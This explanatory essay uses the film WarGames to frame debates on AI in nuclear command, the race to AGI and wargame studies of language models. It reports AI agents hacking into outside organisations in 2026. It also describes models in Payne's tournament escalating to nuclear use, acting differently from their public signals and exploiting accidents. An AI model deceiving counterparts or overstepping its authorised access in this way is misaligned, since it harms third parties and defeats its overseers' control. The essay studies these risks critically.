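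Its weakness is that it could respond to a false alarm. The Washington Times describes Perimeter as needing signs of an actual nuclear strike, whereas a system meant to respond before warheads land has to act on warning. The officers in *WarGames* are saved because they wait to hear whether a warhead has landed, and such a system would remove that wait. Responses chosen in advance don't help if the attack isn't real. A country can also reduce the time pressure by relying on forces that survive a first strike, such as submarines, and Kimball wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. But submarine crews still need an order, and Lowther and McGiffin were worried that nobody would be left to give one.

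Experienced people may turn to automation under the pressure of a possible nuclear attack. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Ross Andersen's 2023 article in The Atlantic, describes a crisis game that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford designed in 2018. Groups that included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers had played it 115 times by then. Players act as a US president and cabinet facing a possible nuclear first strike, and they learn that the enemy has a cyberweapon that may cut the president's link to the nuclear forces.

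Some players delegated launch authority to officers at the missile sites. This kept humans in the decision, but not the president, who alone has the authority under American rules. Schneider was more disturbed that, in many games, players wanted to automate the launch completely and let algorithms decide when to strike back. They wanted a system like the WOPR, the computer that controls the missiles in WarGames. McKittrick, the film's engineer, wants the machine because crews disobey orders, while these players feared that their orders would never reach the crews. A game is weak evidence of what leaders would do with real weapons. Still, governments have made all their promises about human control in peacetime, and the games suggest why those promises might be harder to keep in a crisis.

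### Is the film looking at the wrong danger?

Almost nobody in the official debate defends letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, so some specialists find the popular image of such a machine unhelpful. On 24 January 2025, CSIS held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems. *ChatNC3*, Breaking Defense's account of the event, begins with fears of a "WarGames-like accidental apocalypse", then explains that neither speaker wanted AI to decide on a strike.

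Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, spoke for the motion in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). She accepted AI almost everywhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) except in the automated release of weapons. She said AI already helps to process signals from missile-warning sensors, and that any time software saves in identifying a missile and plotting its path is time a person can spend thinking. She was noticeably less keen on having AI generate the American response, and Cotton's options in minutes could lead close to that.

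Paul Scharre, who once led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, answered that a human in the loop can still lose control. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while its operators, who were nominally in charge, did not understand what it was doing. Scharre also argued that AI copes badly with situations outside its training data, and that there is no data on nuclear war. Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens his general point, but they still lack data on nuclear war, and an enemy can still tamper with their data.

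Mineiro's best answer was that responsibility for a nuclear strike is always clear, because the president orders it. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether one could always trace responsibility if AI had contributed to the information behind the order and something went wrong. "No. You would not," Mineiro said. This exchange is closer to the real dispute than any discussion of launch codes, because both speakers would leave the decision to the president but disagreed about how far to trust the information the president receives.

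Kimball reaches a similar view from an arms control perspective. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and worries about algorithms that give a stressed president a list of counterstrike options. He would keep AI that assists with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI from choosing targets in nuclear war plans.

Leo Keay also thinks the idea of a machine launching nuclear weapons is a distraction, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Keay argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation. Building on simulations at King's College London, Keay gave a large language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran simulated crises hundreds of times,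 including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The side that used nuclear weapons first tended to do so when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was in question. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare.

The doctrine and war games used as inputs probably influenced the results, although Keay reports that exercises with human players had similar outcomes. The results only partly match the film, in which none of WOPR's simulated wars has a winner. Keay's simulations rarely produced a winner either, but some produced limited nuclear wars that stopped short of catastrophe, which a planner could take as a warning or as encouragement.

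The complaint that *WarGames* points at the wrong danger applies better to the way people quote the film than to the film itself. Coda Story notes that discussions of the plot usually focus on the computer nearly launching the missiles and overlook that it first shows false data to commanders, who believe it. For most of the film, WOPR misleads people who remain in charge, which is the danger Scharre fears. Falken persuades the general by arguing that an all-out Soviet attack makes no sense because it would invite the Soviet Union's own destruction.

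Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reasoned in much the same way in September 1983, a few months after the film came out. His screens showed five American missiles approaching, but he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five, and he knew that the warning system was new. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, explains that the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Messmer expects that AI in early warning could give leaders more time, but could also produce false alarms that are harder to question, because people often cannot work out how a neural network reached its answer.

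The film is a poorer guide to subtler mistakes. WOPR's false attack is enormous, and a telephone call to three bases exposes it. If an AI summary leaves out one doubtful sensor reading, nobody has a reason to call and check. *WarGames* also covers only the danger of trusting computers too much. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, told Coda Story that officials who expect fakes may stop trusting good data, and a general who distrusts the screen could dismiss a real warning.

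### Being free to refuse

Coda Story also returns to the start of the plot, a surprise drill in which 22% of the missile commanders fail to launch. One of them wants to speak to somebody on the telephone before he kills 20 million people. Officials bring in the computer because the humans in the loop used their judgement. A person's presence can't be a safeguard unless that person is able to refuse, and McKittrick wants people there only as long as they comply.

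This does not mean that real crews should feel free to refuse. Cotton told CSIS that he wants nuclear officers to know when to shoot, whether an order is authentic and whether a message has told them to stop. He did not include judging the president's decision. Mineiro described the requirement as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. McKittrick's solution was terrible, but he had identified a real problem. Crews who turned down a fifth of valid orders would fail the first half of the requirement, and an enemy who knew it might be less deterred.

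The freedom to refuse matters more at an earlier stage, among the officers who assess a warning and the president who hears their advice. Podvig gave Coda Story two examples of how differently people respond to errors at this stage. In the United States, a faulty computer chip repeatedly produced false missile alerts, and on two occasions staff began to follow the procedure for a real attack even though everyone seemed to realise it was an error. In Russia, when an erroneous preliminary launch command went out, only one division command post carried out the procedure. The others decided it had to be a mistake, because no crisis had preceded it.

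Judgement of this kind needs time and a second source of information, and the statements from Lima, Shenzhen and the NPT conference contain no commitment to provide either. Senator Gillibrand's bill comes closer because it includes a procedure for referring odd results to further review. People also need to know what will happen to them if they doubt the machine. Petrov was right to doubt it, but according to Messmer he received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

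## How writers on AI risk use the film

General Cotton mentioned WOPR to describe a machine that his command did not have. Writers on AI risk use it to describe systems that companies are already building, most of which have no connection to missiles. Not everyone welcomes the comparison. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists *WarGames* with *The Terminator* among the sources of a familiar fear, in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war by firing missiles itself or by convincing people that an attack is coming. That is roughly the film's plot. Writers who take AI risk seriously have often drawn on something else in the film, starting with its last line.

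### "Not to play" and the race to build AGI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which honoured *WarGames* in 2023. In his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he applied the film's line "the only winning move is not to play" to AI. He was arguing against a strategy that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI faster than its rivals and restrict their access to chips. It would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate.

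Tegmark expects that China would race in response and that both sides would cut corners on safety to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, so the only winning move is not to play.

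WOPR has better grounds for its conclusion than writers who apply it to an AI race. It runs through all its war scenarios and finds no winner, but nobody can play out every possible AI race. Supporters of racing think one side can win, and Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep their advantage.

Tegmark replies that whoever wins the race will lose control of what they have built, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He points out that Amodei and other supporters of the entente accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but expect to stay in control. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether developers will be able to control AGI. If a company could do so reliably, the race would have a winner and the film's line would not apply. Tegmark's main evidence is the poor state of control methods. He notes, for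 example, that most alignment work trains models not to *say* bad things rather than not to want them. This evidence justifies caution but doesn't prove that nobody will learn to control AGI in time.

One commenter on the essay suggested that the dispute also depends on whether people are more afraid of losing control to machines or of living under permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely might accept a considerable risk of losing control to machines.

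The film also makes stopping an AGI race look easier than it would be. WOPR can end the crisis alone because the Soviet Union never attacked, but if one country stopped building AGI, its rival could carry on. Another commenter objected that the winning move is "agreement", which is different from not playing.

Tegmark's plan starts with each country adopting safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, rather than with a treaty. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, but would have to hold back AGI until they could give a numerical safety guarantee. He compares this to the rules for nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. The United States and China could then press other countries to follow.

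This is consistent with Tegmark's argument, since a government that believed it would gain nothing by winning would have no reason to race. But both governments would have to believe this, and Tegmark hasn't persuaded everyone who shares his concerns. He has since described a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely", typically because its members think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather their own group built it.

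### A machine that does what it was built to do

Tegmark's argument does not require a malicious machine. He writes that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile does not care whether the missile has goals in any human sense. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also rejects the idea of a machine with a will of its own, but is much more confident that people can control AI.

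Desai was responding to a series of break-ins in 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into outside organisations. News reports described agents "going rogue". In *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), Mapping Ignorance's reprint of the article, Desai says that only humans go rogue. The phrase suggests that the companies could have done little to prevent the break-ins. In Desai's view, people who give software a goal without specifying what it may do should not be surprised when it tries every option. Computer scientists have recognised this for decades, and Desai calls it the "WarGames problem".

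At the end of WarGames, the computer WOPR searches for the launch codes because it needs them to finish its game, and its instructions don't rule out launching real missiles.

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether anyone knows how to keep AI under control. According to the original headline of Desai's *The ‘War Games’ problem*, computer science has long understood what it takes. This is true of much ordinary software, because a programmer can list the permitted actions and block the rest. Developers can restrict a large language model's access in the same way, but they shape its behaviour through training and then have to test the result. Tegmark doubts that anyone knows how to control a system smarter than its makers. The film also suggests that restricting access may not be enough, since WOPR starts without the launch codes and sets out to find them.

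Desai is right about responsibility, because a company chooses what an agent can access. The company can still be responsible for a system it does not fully control, as McKittrick is when he puts WOPR in charge of the missiles.

In *Which games not to play*, Tom Crick (2026), a British professor who writes about technology and public policy, is more interested in McKittrick's decision than in WOPR's instructions. He admires the film's last line but thinks the harder question is what people should never have delegated. When a missile officer hesitates over an irreversible act, his superiors treat the hesitation as a defect and engineer it away without asking whether it contains useful judgement. Crick stresses that WOPR is "not malicious" and works exactly as designed, but cannot adequately distinguish exploring a decision from having the authority to make it.

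Better instructions might have kept WOPR away from the launch codes, but it would still have replaced the missile crews. Crick cites the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that a system can meet its specification and still create serious hazards. The launch bans proposed in Congress follow the same reasoning, since they would forbid officials to hand a launch decision to a machine, however well engineers have written its instructions.

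### Payne's simulated crises

In his post *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used the film to introduce an experiment. The title comes from WOPR's invitation to Lightman, and the subtitle jokingly calls the simulation "a WOPR". Payne's paper, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), describes a tournament between three large language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

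The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it sent a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

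In all 21 games at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts or demonstrations, and in 95% both did. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes, the kind that could destroy a country. The rates for each model were lower, because one player was enough for a game to count:

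| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the 7% for Gemini represents a single game.

Other accounts have confused these rates. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents the figure for signalling by both sides as if it covered all signalling, although the article's text is correct. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* and Payne's own post both wrongly report that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers responses to all nuclear-level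 actions, including signals. After tactical use or worse, the rate was 18%. Neither Axios nor the university mentioned *WarGames*, so the comparison was Payne's own.

Eight of the 30 options involved making a concession, and no model ever chose one of them. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when little was at stake, which built trust, but once the crisis became nuclear it usually went further than it had signalled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it went further than it had signalled at both low and high stakes.

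Deadlines changed the results most. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and never won. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game it played and won 75% of them. Claude won every open-ended game but a third of those with a deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then ordered a broad nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe under one framing may be dangerous under another. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

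### Accidents and rules

GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars were accidents. To imitate technical failures and misunderstandings, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had made the move. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a broad nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in a single game.

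*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post named after this result, criticises Payne's chart for counting the accidents as the models' own behaviour and so encouraging alarming headlines. The criticism of the chart is fair, although Payne explains the accidents in the surrounding text. Accidents happened in 86% of games and may have raised some of the lower rates too. But the models also gave reasons for choosing tactical strikes, so accidents cannot account for all of those strikes.

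In Payne's games, a model could not tell when its opponent had escalated by accident. Officers in the middle of *WarGames* are in a similar position when they prepare to retaliate for an attack that no Soviet leader has ordered. Some of Payne's models also tried to benefit from their own accidents by letting their opponents think they were reckless.

In the film, WOPR learns restraint by playing against itself. In the study, Claude's game against a copy of itself ended in a knockout after seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played its copy only once, so the study did not test whether more practice would have taught restraint.

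Payne's rules also made nuclear war winnable. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Every game had a winner, and the earlier turns available to the models showed that escalation brought gains. In the film, WOPR chooses restraint because none of its simulations has a winner.

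*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This looks like Desai's *WarGames* problem, in which a player has a goal and too few limits on how to pursue it. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's study affected the results.

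### What the games can tell people

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) takes its title from a different film computer, HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between language models provide data about the models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalated, because the classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Models trained on these texts are exposed to far less about backing down. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, including how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

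Their objection holds against anyone who treats Payne's results as a forecast of human behaviour, but it matters less to Payne's practical concern. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but militaries already use these models for decision support, and he expects them to do so more. If a model helps write the options a president sees, the president's advisers need data about that model.

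Newer models have already replaced the three that Payne tested, as he predicted, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of his tournament with their successors. The closest large study is Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, mostly threats. These rates are not comparable with Payne's, because each model answered single questions instead of trying to win a long contest. The researchers put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions.

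*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which launching is always the best move under the rules. Jensen and colleagues summarise its finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports an informal test of a conventional strike that would kill civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5's choices depended heavily on the victims' nationality, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. Because results can differ this much between languages and between closely related models, Payne's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are a poor guide to what a current Claude would do.

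AI could also make a crisis worse without recommending a strike. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the use is safe. For now, Matlin would use such games to look for failures in the models themselves. One reason is that a language model can both choose a player's moves and decide their results, so its mistakes become facts in the game. WOPR has both roles in *WarGames*, where it fights the simulated war and produces the picture of it that NORAD's officers take for real.
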